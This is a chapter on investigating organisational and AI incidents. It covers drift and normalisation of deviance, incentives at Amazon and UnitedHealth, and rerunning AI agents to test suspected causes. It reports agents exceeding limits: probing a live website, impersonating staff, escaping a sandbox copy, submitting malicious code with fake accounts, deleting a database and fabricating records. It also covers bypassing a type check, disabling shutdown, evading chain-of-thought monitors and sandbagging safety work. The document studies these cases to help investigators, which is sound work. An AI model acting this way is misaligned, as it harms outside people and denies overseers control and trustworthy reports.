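In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen, who also proposed AcciMap, pictured an organisation's way of working as a point moving within three boundaries: bankruptcy, more work than staff can bear, and the limit of safe performance. Managers push the point away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff push it away from overwork by finding easier ways to do things. Both pushes tend to move it towards the safety boundary.

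This can happen without anyone being reckless. People vary how they work all the time, and Rasmussen compared this variation to the random movement of gas molecules. They tend to keep the variations that save money or effort. Staff notice the savings at once, but they usually can't see the safety boundary until somebody crosses it.

Extra safeguards may help less than one would hope. When a system has several layers of protection, removing one usually has no visible effect, because the others still work. Suppose developers stop reading the code that an AI tool writes because they expect the testers to catch any errors, while the testers cut back because they expect the developers to read the code. Each person saves an hour a day, and nobody notices any difference until a bad release. Rasmussen explained several disasters in this way, including the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*,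 which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open. The disaster killed 193 people.

If drift explains an incident, the investigator should find that practice changed gradually, in the direction that saved money or effort, and probably in more than one place. Uber's move from two people in each test car to one fits this pattern well. Drift would be a poor explanation if practice had been stable for years, or if the latest changes had made the work slower and more expensive. The theory's main weakness is that the distance to the boundary has no unit, so nobody can measure it in advance, and investigators may be tempted to conclude after every accident that the organisation must have been close to it.

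### When exceptions become normal

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber O-rings should have sealed it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA's managers had mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to a popular explanation that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule.

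Engineers had found damage to an O-ring as early as 1981, after the second shuttle flight, although the design allowed for none. They analysed the damage, decided there was still a margin of safety and formally accepted the risk. When later flights came back with more damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Damage to the joint, at first an exception, came to be accepted as normal. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance.

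A run of successes can be weak evidence that an exception is safe. The shuttle had flown 24 times before the disaster. Even if the chance of losing it on each flight had been 5 percent, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 0.95²⁴, or about 29 percent. A company that has let an agent work unsupervised 24 times without trouble has similarly weak evidence that the practice is safe.

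The night before the launch, engineers at the rocket's manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them. The discussion had focused on flights with damaged O-rings, which had occurred at both high and low temperatures. When the presidential commission that investigated the disaster included the undamaged flights, it found that all four flights at 63°F or colder had suffered O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or warmer.

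Vaughan's theory predicts a paper trail in which somebody approved each exception and later approvals refer to earlier ones. It also predicts that insiders will talk openly about the practice, because they don't think of it as breaking a rule, and that an outsider who compares it with the original standard will be shocked.

The choice of theory affects the remedy. If cost pressure is moving everyone towards the boundary, managers can ease the pressure or make the boundary visible. But people who believe that an exception is safe will probably keep making it even if they have plenty of time and money. They need somebody outside the team to compare current practice with the original standard. Many organisations presumably need both remedies, and Vaughan herself gives production pressure a large part in her account of *Challenger*.

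Both theories came from studying disasters, so neither tells us how many organisations drift, or normalise exceptions, without ever having one.

### Where incentives leave traces

An investigator can look for incentives in documents that most organisations keep anyway:

| Evidence | What to find out | A trap |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Who set the number, who saw the results, what happened to people who missed it | A target that nobody enforces may change very little |
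| Bonus and promotion rules | Whether preventing harm counted for anything | The people who actually got promoted may not match the written criteria |
| Staffing | Who used to do the job, and who covers absences | A smaller team isn't neglect if the work has shrunk too |
| Budgets | How spending on checks changed compared with spending on new products | Some checks become cheaper without getting worse |
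| Launch calendars | Whether the date was fixed before the test results came in | A launch may have kept its date because the tests went well |
| Ignored warnings | Who gave the warning, who received it and what they replied | Some warnings are wrong |
| Power to stop the work | Who had it, who has used it and what happened to them afterwards | A right that nobody has ever used may exist only on paper |

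Warnings tend to get the most attention after an accident, and some deserve it. Officials responsible for Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used automated calculations to demand money back from welfare recipients, had legal advice casting doubt on it before it began. But an investigator should also count the warnings that turned out to be groundless. If a company received 200 warnings in a year and one came true, the managers who set that one aside may have had no good way to tell it from the rest. OpenAI's managers had a more specific signal, their testers' unease about the GPT-4o update, but even those testers didn't name the problem.

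Interviewers can more easily judge whether staff had the power to stop the work. They can ask when somebody last halted a launch or a test, and whether that person's next performance review mentioned it.

### Testing whether the incentive mattered

Finding an incentive doesn't show that it contributed to the incident. The most useful test is a comparison between people who were subject to it and people who weren't. Suppose a company gives half its teams a target for using AI, and counts serious incidents per 10,000 software changes in the six months before and after:

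| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Teams with the target | 4 | 9 |
| Teams without it | 4 | 6 |

Incidents rose by 5 in the teams with the target, but they also rose by 2 in the other teams, perhaps because everybody was learning a new tool. The best estimate of the target's effect is therefore

(9 − 4) − (6 − 4) = 3.

This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. If managers gave the target to the teams already keenest on AI, those teams might have had more trouble anyway.

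Rates can also hide an effect. If the target leads a team to make 30,000 changes instead of 20,000, and each change is as risky as before, the team will have 50% more outages. The company could truthfully say that AI-assisted changes are no more dangerous than others, while its customers experience more failures.

Checking the order of events is an easier test. An incentive can't explain behaviour that began before anybody had heard of it, so investigators need the date when staff learned of a target, which may be well before it took effect.

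Some people may also say that they acted on the incentive. Their accounts are useful, but people who made a mistake have a reason to blame pressure from above, and people who still work for the company have a reason not to. A message from before the incident ("just let it run, we're behind on our numbers") is stronger evidence than a statement made afterwards. The absence of such messages proves less, since people can respond to an incentive without discussing it.

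### The outage at Amazon Web Services

The Kiro outage of December 2025 shows how far public evidence can take these tests. The Financial Times relied on Amazon employees, most of whom it did not name, and Amazon disputed much of what they said:

| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| The event | Kiro's changes interrupted a system for 13 hours | A brief and "extremely limited" interruption to one service in one region |
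| The cause | The tool had its operator's permissions, and nobody else had to approve the changes | A user's misconfigured access role, which could have caused the same problem with any tool |
| The role of AI | Letting the agent work without intervention made the outage foreseeable | A coincidence |
| A second event | Yes, in recent months | No second event affected AWS |
| Pressure to use AI | A target of 80 percent of developers using it every week | The public rebuttal doesn't discuss it |

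Some of this conflict may be about wording. In its public rebuttal, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Employees had said that the second incident involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. Both sides could be right if something broke inside Amazon without any customer noticing. The same article places the December outage in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China, so that outage was small.

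The missing approval is more important. According to The Decoder, the engineers "didn't need" the usual second approval. If so, somebody had set up access to a live system without that requirement, and the engineers weren't bypassing a rule. The investigator needs to find out who set it up that way and why. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review, also suggests a gap in the organisation's controls. The Decoder says this remedy fits poorly with an explanation based on user error. The two are compatible, because a second reviewer is a sensible protection against user error, but only the organisation could have provided that protection.

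The case for blaming the 80 percent target is much weaker. As reported, a developer could meet it by asking an AI tool to explain a few lines of code once a week, without letting an agent act on a live service. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* adds that the target could increase as adoption rises. That might put more pressure on developers, but it still wouldn't require them to skip a check. According to Gizmodo, Amazon also advised employees to use Kiro rather than outside tools such as OpenAI's Codex. That may explain why the engineer was using Kiro, but another agent with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment.

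An indirect route is more plausible. Managers who have to report high adoption may be reluctant to add approval steps that make AI tools slower to use. To show this, an investigator would need evidence that nobody has published, such as a 2025 email rejecting a proposal for mandatory review of Kiro's changes because it would discourage developers from using the tool.

Amazon also told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That is relevant to the risk of each change, but not to whether the push for AI led to more changes, or to more of them going ahead without a human watching.

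### The deleted reference and the revised guideline

The argument came up again in March 2026 over Amazon's shopping website, which a different part of the company runs. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four high-severity incidents in a single week, including six hours when shoppers couldn't check out or see prices. The internal document whose reference to AI was deleted concerned a pattern of incidents, including these four, going back to the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times saw the versions from before and after the deletion.

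The deletion left staff at the meeting with one less cause to discuss. A manager may have removed the claim to protect the AI programme, or somebody may have checked the incidents and found that it was wrong. The document's edit history would show who removed it and when, and the records of each incident would show whether it was true.

Amazon's explanation partly supports the original wording. The company says that none of the incidents involved code written by AI, but that in the one involving AI tools, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Fortune also quotes the company as saying that the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with that account. If the engineer would not have made the change without the agent's advice, both the advice and the outdated wiki page pass the but-for test. Amazon may also have considered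 fewer incidents than the document covered, since the document described a pattern going back several months.

Roytburg reports, citing CNBC, that senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote to staff that safeguards for generative AI weren't yet fully established. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most important parts of the site. Tom's Hardware reported that senior engineers would now have to approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies introducing this requirement. Treadwell's note is the best public evidence of neglect, because a senior manager appears to be saying that people were using the tools before the company had worked out how to use them safely. However, it is evidence only about the shopping site, not AWS.

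Staffing is another possible factor. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, while planning to spend $200 billion in a year, much of it on AI infrastructure. An investigator applying Rasmussen's theory would ask whether the remaining engineers had less time to check each other's work. But the January cuts came too late to explain the Kiro outage, and the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers. Only team-level records could show whether the people who left had been reviewing changes.

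In October 2026 Amazon revised its role guideline for software engineers, which describes what it expects of them. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, summarises the change as putting results for customers ahead of how much AI people use. In the accompanying memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (2026), Terkowitz, a senior Amazon engineer, acknowledges that the company has in some cases measured teams by their adoption of AI tools or their use of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Terkowitz calls such metrics "deeply flawed" and warns that they could do harm "if used as a target instead of a measure".

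That is Goodhart's law. The memo also confirms part of what employees told the Financial Times, which is that Amazon tracked adoption. It doesn't confirm the figure of 80 percent or connect the tracking to an outage. Terkowitz's examples of harm are higher costs and needlessly complicated code. The memo defends the metrics on the grounds that they correlate well with the outputs that matter, partly because the teams that have embraced AI most deliver more. Even if this is right, teams that deliver more can also cause more failures.

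The revision could serve as a natural experiment. If some managers stop tracking adoption and others continue, Amazon could compare their teams' incidents before and after October 2026, as in the table of invented figures above. But the memo also urges every engineer who hasn't yet adopted AI to do so as soon as possible, so the pressure may not have fallen much and the result might be hard to interpret.

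So it remains unproven that the target changed how anybody used or supervised Kiro, or that teams under more pressure to adopt AI had more outages than others. Amazon may well be able to settle both points from its own records. It says it reviews incidents through a formal process whether or not they affect customers, and it wrote an internal post-mortem on this one.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

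The evidence of an incentive is much more direct for nH Predict, an algorithm that forecasts how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with records of millions of earlier patients. The algorithm belongs to naviHealth, which was bought in 2020 by UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private version of the public insurance for older Americans. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so a shorter stay saves the insurer money.

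Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees for *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023). They reported that naviHealth expected its case managers to keep the length of patients' stays within 3 percent of the algorithm's forecast, and tightened this to 1 percent in 2023. Staff who strayed too far from the forecast risked discipline or dismissal. One former case manager said she had come to see herself as making money for the company when she was supposed to be advocating for patients.

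On a forecast of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. No case manager could get that close to the forecast for every patient, so the company presumably looked at averages. With an average, if one patient has an infection and stays ten days longer than forecast, the case manager can get back to the target only if other patients leave a combined ten days early.

The target also makes the usual check on the algorithm unreliable, in which somebody at naviHealth compares the forecasts with how long patients actually stayed. If staff have been ending stays on the forecast date, the two will match closely, and the tool will look very accurate whether or not patients were ready to go home. A later version trained on those stays would also learn from discharge dates that the earlier forecasts had influenced.

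An investigator with access to the records could subtract each patient's forecast from their actual length of stay. If doctors and patients were making the decisions, the differences should vary widely, because people recover at different speeds. If staff were steering towards the forecast, the differences should cluster around zero, and more tightly after the target went from 3 percent to 1 percent. Running the algorithm on similar patients in ordinary Medicare, whose carers never saw its forecasts, would show how much variation to expect without steering.

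A US Senate subcommittee has published some figures, though they measure something different. In *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the majority staff of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported how often UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused requests for approval of care after a hospital stay:

| Year | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.9% |
| 2021 | 16.3% |
| 2022 | 22.7% |

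For nursing homes alone, the refusal rate in 2022 was nine times the 2019 rate. The rise is good evidence that UnitedHealth became stricter over these years, but much weaker evidence that the nH Predict algorithm caused the refusals. The 1 percent target in STAT's reporting came in 2023, after the rise. The targets also concerned the length of stays, whereas the subcommittee's figures cover care that patients or their doctors asked permission for in advance.

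UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict to make coverage decisions, which it says follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. It describes the tool as a guide that helps staff tell families and carers what sort of help a patient may need. It also said that the Senate report misrepresented its practices. This account doesn't explain why the company would measure case managers on keeping within 1 percent of the tool's forecast if the forecast was only a guide. Case managers decided which patients to refer to a doctor for a possible refusal, so pressure on them could affect the outcome even if the company is right that a doctor signed each refusal and was not required to follow the forecast.

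Families of patients sued in Minnesota in November 2023. Their complaint alleges that the algorithm has an error rate of 90 percent, because about nine in ten of the refusals that patients appealed were overturned. This is a poor estimate of the error rate because it counts only refusals that were appealed. The complaint also says that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. If that applies to these refusals, patients appealed 20 of every 10,000 and won 18 of those appeals. The appeals don't show how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong, and the people who appeal probably have stronger cases than most.

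In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two go ahead. These allege that UnitedHealth broke its contracts with members and failed to deal with them in good faith. They rest partly on its policy documents, which said that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The ruling didn't settle whether the allegations were true.

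The case against the incentive is stronger here than in the Kiro outage. The target was precise and reportedly backed by penalties, and former staff say it shaped their work. The public record still does not show how many patients went home earlier than they would have without the target, or how many of them were worse off as a result.

### An evaluator that reported its own lapse

Outsiders had to reconstruct what happened at Amazon and UnitedHealth from leaks. In November 2026 Trajectory Labs, a small company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published an account that included its own failures.

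The incidents happened in October. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) summarises how Trajectory gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers, which didn't exist, on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes AI benchmarks. They tried to get into non-public parts of the site and pretended to be Epoch staff. Trajectory then redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they twice worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, published on the same day as Trajectory's report, counts three events and says that the agents accessed no private data.

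The instruction never to give up and the agents' internet access are obvious possible causes. Trajectory also named a gap in supervision that opened when a manager went on medical leave. People often fall ill, so the absence itself is a poor root cause. An investigator would want to know why nobody took over the manager's duties, whether anyone else had the authority to stop the test, and whether that person was watching. The gap might trace back to a tight budget, a client deadline, or just a young company that had never needed a deputy before.

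The repeated returns to the live site also need explaining. After the first, somebody at Trajectory could have stopped the whole test until the agents had no route to the site. If the team noticed and decided to carry on, an investigator following Vaughan's theory would look for the reasoning that made this seem acceptable. If nobody noticed, the problem was monitoring. A log of who saw which alert, and when, would show which of these happened.

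Trajectory's admission is fairly credible because it is embarrassing, but it may be incomplete. Neely points out that both organisations had reputations to protect, and argues that each was open partly because it knew the other would publish. A company may also find it easier to admit that it lacked cover for a sick colleague than that it had sold a test it couldn't supervise. There is no evidence that Trajectory sold such a test, but its own report would be unlikely to include any.

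Epoch proposed that companies doing this kind of testing should, at a minimum, get consent from anyone whose systems might be affected, monitor tests while they run, and report fully afterwards. The monitoring standard is the closest match to the lapse that Trajectory described. It would need to include cover for absences, because even an excellent monitoring policy can depend on one person to carry it out.

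## Rerunning the AI system to test a suspected cause

Trajectory's instruction never to give up looks like an obvious cause, and investigators can check whether it is. With the same model and a copy of the setup, they could delete the instruction, run the test another hundred times and count how often the agents leave the test. This is a counterfactual rerun, which means running the system again with one condition changed to see whether the behaviour changes.

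Crash investigators can rerun only the machine's part in a crash. Uber could rerun the Tempe crash with newer software, but nobody could repeat it with Vasquez in the driver's seat without her phone. In an agent incident, the part that chose the harmful action is software, so investigators can repeatedly return it to the moment before the action, with the same text as input and no record of what came next.

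Rerunning an AI system without the suspected cause is a but-for test carried out in practice. Because a language model can respond differently to the same text, the result is usually a difference between how often the behaviour occurs with the suspected cause and how often it occurs without it. Unlike retraining the model on a different label, a rerun doesn't change the model, so it can show what in the situation triggered the behaviour but not how the model acquired the tendency.

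### From transcript to comparison

AI Investigations, an open guide for people who look into AI incidents, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post about what its researchers call "model forensics", describe much the same work. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Preserve the transcript and the files. Investigators need the whole message history and a snapshot of the file system, along with the exact model version, its settings and its system prompt.
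2. Rebuild the environment with the same files, tools and permissions, but cut off from anything real. If the agent used a live website, another language model can invent the site's replies.
3. Reproduce the behaviour without changing anything. If it never recurs, there is nothing to compare.
4. Write down the rival hypotheses, with a prediction for each that the others don't share.
5. Change one factor and run the system again, many times.
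6. Compare the rates.

The first step is to preserve the evidence, and this is easy to get wrong in the first hour because stopping an agent can destroy that evidence. AI Investigations recommends revoking the agent's credentials first, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and then killing it. Investigators should also check whether the agent could write to its own records. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database and then fabricated records. There is no standard for preserving an agent's session, so investigators have to rely on whatever the company happened to keep.

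The fourth step matters because the same act can need very different remedies depending on its cause. Suppose an agent deletes the code that monitors it. If it was only trying to make a program faster, a filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them may be enough. An agent that meant to escape monitoring would look for a way around the filter. The post lists ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have a more ordinary explanation. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. They stopped doing so when Rajamanoharan and Nanda made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths.

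Changing exactly one factor is hard. If investigators cut off an agent's internet access to see whether it mattered, the agent may also realise that it is in a closed test. Two factors can also each be enough to cause the incident, like the silent model and the muted pagers in the hospital example, so removing only one does not prevent it. In a transcript that covers thirty hours of work, it may be unclear where to start. Investigators can restart the agent from the middle, see whether the harmful act is already likely, and keep halving the remaining stretch until they find the step where the act becomes much more likely.

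### How many runs are enough

If a model misbehaves in 13 percent of runs, ten reruns will all fail to show the behaviour about a quarter of the time (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25). An investigator who stopped after ten clean reruns could wrongly report that the incident was a fluke.

Comparing two conditions takes more runs still. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Trajectory's agents leave the test in 15 of 50 runs with the instruction never to give up (30 percent), and in 9 of 50 without it (18 percent). For rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ from *n*₁ and *n*₂ runs, an approximate 95 percent interval for the difference is

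(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂).

Here the interval is 12 ± 17 percentage points, or −5 to 29, so the instruction might explain nearly all of the departures or none of them. With 400 runs in each condition and the same rates, the interval would shrink to 12 ± 6, which would show that the instruction contributes.

The formula breaks down when the behaviour never occurs, because it then implies no uncertainty at all. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing nothing in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

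(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an incident does not occur in 30 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, and after 300 runs without one it could be as high as about 1 percent. At 1 percent, a company whose agents do a million tasks a day would have 10,000 incidents a day.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and the type errors

The model-forensics researchers gave Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a seemingly small task. It had to add an automatic check for type errors (places where code may handle the wrong kind of data) to a software library, then commit one file, which means saving it to the project's history. The library already had a great many type errors, and the check would block the commit until they were all fixed. In 13 percent of runs, Kimi went against its instructions and committed the file without fixing them all.

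Kimi's chain of thought suggested a motive, with remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work". The researchers treated this as a hypothesis and tested it alongside two others:

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laziness: Kimi avoids the work | With fewer errors to fix, workarounds become steadily rarer | They did |
| Misunderstanding: Kimi thinks it shouldn't fix the errors | If someone describes the situation in the third person and asks what to do, Kimi sometimes advises leaving the errors | It never did |
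| Hidden bad intent: Kimi knows the developer would object, and covers up | Given a choice of how widely to have its work reviewed, Kimi picks the narrow review more often after a workaround than after honest work | It didn't |

"Laziness" here means behaviour that depends on the amount of work. The first result fits laziness well, but it would also fit a model that can fix five errors but not five hundred, or one that treats a huge rewrite as outside its job. The second result counts against that last explanation if Kimi's answers to questions reflect how it treats the task while doing it, though the British inquiry below found that such answers may not.

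The researchers call the third result inconclusive. Kimi may have suspected a test, found the choice of review confusing, or missed that the narrow review would hide the workaround. Or it may have known that the developer would object but been unwilling to conceal what it had done. In general, the researchers recommend changing one's mind very little when a prediction fails, because a badly built experiment is often the more likely explanation. They conclude that Kimi's laziness was real and that there is no substantial evidence of misalignment, which they define as knowingly acting against the developer's wishes.

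The team could add a positive control by giving the same choice to a model they had trained to cover up its shortcuts. If that model reliably picked the narrow review, Kimi's failure to do so would be stronger evidence against a cover-up. The sample would also have to be large, because at a workaround rate of 13 percent, it takes about 770 runs to collect 100 workarounds to examine.

### The UK AI Security Institute's inquiry into its own test

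In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times on several models, with internet access and some safety filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

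Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", so perhaps it mistook a real person for a character in the exercise. If so, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by editing a summary of the model's earlier work. A model can process only so much text at once, so on long tasks the software around it periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary. They made such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real human with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real.

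They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16, with up to 50 turns per run. A simulator without internet access supplied the result of every action. They counted a run as continuing the attack if the model carried out, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer.

With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 still continued in all 25 runs. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, the true rate was probably at least 88 percent, so the clarifications probably had at most a small effect. When the team then added a section to the summary explicitly forbidding the attack, the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

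That last result is also a positive control, because it shows that Mythos 5 was using the summary and that the experiment could detect a change. The model responded to an order but not to facts about who would get hurt. Still, ignoring a direct prohibition 3 times in 25 is alarming (the 95 percent interval is roughly 4 to 30 percent). Developers would normally put such a prohibition in the main instructions, though, where a model might follow it more reliably.

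The team also stopped the model at the same point and asked about the maintainer directly. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but when it resumed the task, it attacked anyway. Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which didn't continue the attack in any of its 225 runs. The gap depends partly on how the question is worded. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

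So a simple misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. They listed 15 bad arguments for believing that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, which appeared in 90 percent of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files too. They found no bad arguments for believing that the maintainer was real.

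This one-sidedness is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems. The maintainer was real, so there was plenty of good evidence for the right conclusion and little need for bad arguments. A better reason to suspect motivated reasoning is that Mythos 5 used bad arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

The reruns also can't measure how much words like "persona" and "sim" in AISI's original summary contributed in July, because the team replaced them with neutral ones in every version. They can't show why the model chose the plan either, because each run began when the model was about to submit the code.

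### Anthropic's replays of the same incident

Anthropic, which made the model, had access to the same transcripts. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's findings, the company reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic replayed the worst run from several points, some of them before the attack had begun. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises the results:

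| Where the replay began | Transcript as it was | Transcript edited |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Began the attack in 83% of replays | 13%, with a note in the model's earlier reasoning that its actions might harm real people |
| Middle or late in the attack | Stopped by itself in 2% | 5%, with signs that it was dealing with real developers |

In the top row, mentioning real people cut the rate by 70 points, which seems at first to contradict AISI's finding. The bottom row is consistent with that finding, and AISI's reruns also began late. Anthropic proposes that the cause is a kind of "momentum", in which a model that has started on a course of action rarely changes it.

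This is plausible, and if it is right, a safeguard should raise the question of harm before the first step rather than midway through the work. But the two rows differ in more than timing. In the early replays, Anthropic edited the model's own reasoning, which comes close to supplying the conclusion. These replays show that the worry, once present, changes what the model does, but not that evidence would have produced the worry. A cleaner test would insert the same sentence into the model's reasoning early, midway and late.

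AISI's setup probably contributed too. The instructions for this run mistakenly prohibited the intended solution, and Anthropic says success within the rules was "very difficult, if not impossible". Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first and failed. Rerunning the exercise from the beginning with correct instructions would show how often the model goes outside the rules when it has a legitimate way to succeed.

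Both organisations found that newer models did much better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that the two organisations disagree about why. Anthropic thinks its improved training may have helped. AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised that they were being tested.

In AISI's wider evaluation, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated exercises, several times each. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent and Claude Opus 5 in 1 percent. Opus 5.5 never did so in 300 runs, three for each exercise. By the 3/*n* rule, that means a rate below about 1 percent. But if repeats of an exercise nearly always turn out alike, the evidence is closer to 100 independent runs, and the limit rises to 3 percent. Either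 limit applies only to exercises like these and may not hold when the model thinks nobody is testing it.

GPT-5.5 also had a clean record in 500 runs. But when it held back, its reasoning was mainly about practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5's was mainly about harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5 might therefore do worse in an exercise where an attack was easier.

### Why a model's stated reasons aren't enough

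Anthropic had already had to correct a conclusion it drew from models' stated reasoning. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their chain of thought. In September it withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on "what Claude said it believed".

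Reruns were one reason for the change. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic reran the incident with the transcript edited to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed the results of individual actions to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, which suggests that the task had biased the original's judgement.

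The other incidents looked similar from outside but had different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the rate of attacks fell significantly. A clear statement of which systems were in bounds would probably have helped in that incident, but much less in the one involving Mythos 5. In a third incident, an unreleased research model stopped on its own when it realised that its target was real. In reruns it usually carried on, so anyone who read only the original transcript would have overestimated its restraint.

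Anthropic also searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Examples appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but they didn't become more common as training went on, so the training tasks may not have rewarded the biased reasoning directly. Adding more alignment training reduced the bias on a separate test, which is evidence for a remedy but doesn't identify the cause. Anthropic was judging its own product, but its revised account is more credible than the July one because it called the behaviour misaligned after first blaming the setup.

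The chain of thought is still usually the quickest source of hypotheses, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they couldn't have understood their incident without it. But investigators need to test what it suggests. AI Investigations makes the same point about questioning a model afterwards and treats the answers as "artifacts, not testimony". Mythos 5, for example, admitted possible harm more readily when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

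Biased reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic ran a new monitor that reads the chain of thought on the main incidents, and it missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

Newer models may give investigators less reasoning to read. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models, according to Transformer, a publication about AI. OpenAI also found that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their chain of thought. This happened mostly in tests that instructed the models to do so, so the result shows more about what they can do than what they usually do. Even so, a clean chain of thought from such a model is weaker evidence that it did nothing wrong.

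### Patterns spread over many tasks

Reruns can also help explain a pattern that no single transcript would show. Suppose a company's staff suspect that an AI agent does worse work when they ask it to help with safety research. They could write matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as research to make models more capable. Say the agent completes 20 percent of the tasks presented as safety research and 30 percent of the others, without mentioning any reluctance.

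Without a matched comparison, the 20 percent would mean little, since the tasks might just be hard. A small test could also easily miss the gap. By the formula above, the company would need about 145 independent items under each description for the interval to exclude zero, and more if items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

One possible explanation is that the safety versions are harder. If an earlier model showed no gap on the same tasks, that would be evidence against this explanation, because harder tasks should lower the earlier model's performance too. Another is that the agent's reasoning raises ethical doubts about some of the work, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Openly refusing such work might be reasonable. The failure would then be the concealment, and training the agent to do whatever safety researchers ask would be the wrong remedy.

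But even if such doubts often appeared alongside poor work, they might not have lowered the score. To test that, the company could keep the "safety research" label and replace the questionable purpose with a harmless one. If the gap closed, the purpose would be the likely cause, and if it stayed, the cause might be the label.

Running the same tasks on snapshots from different stages of training could show when the gap appeared. That would narrow the search, but many things change during training. Finding the exact cause would probably mean training versions of the model with parts of the process left out, which takes far more compute than rerunning a finished model.

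### What a rerun can't restore

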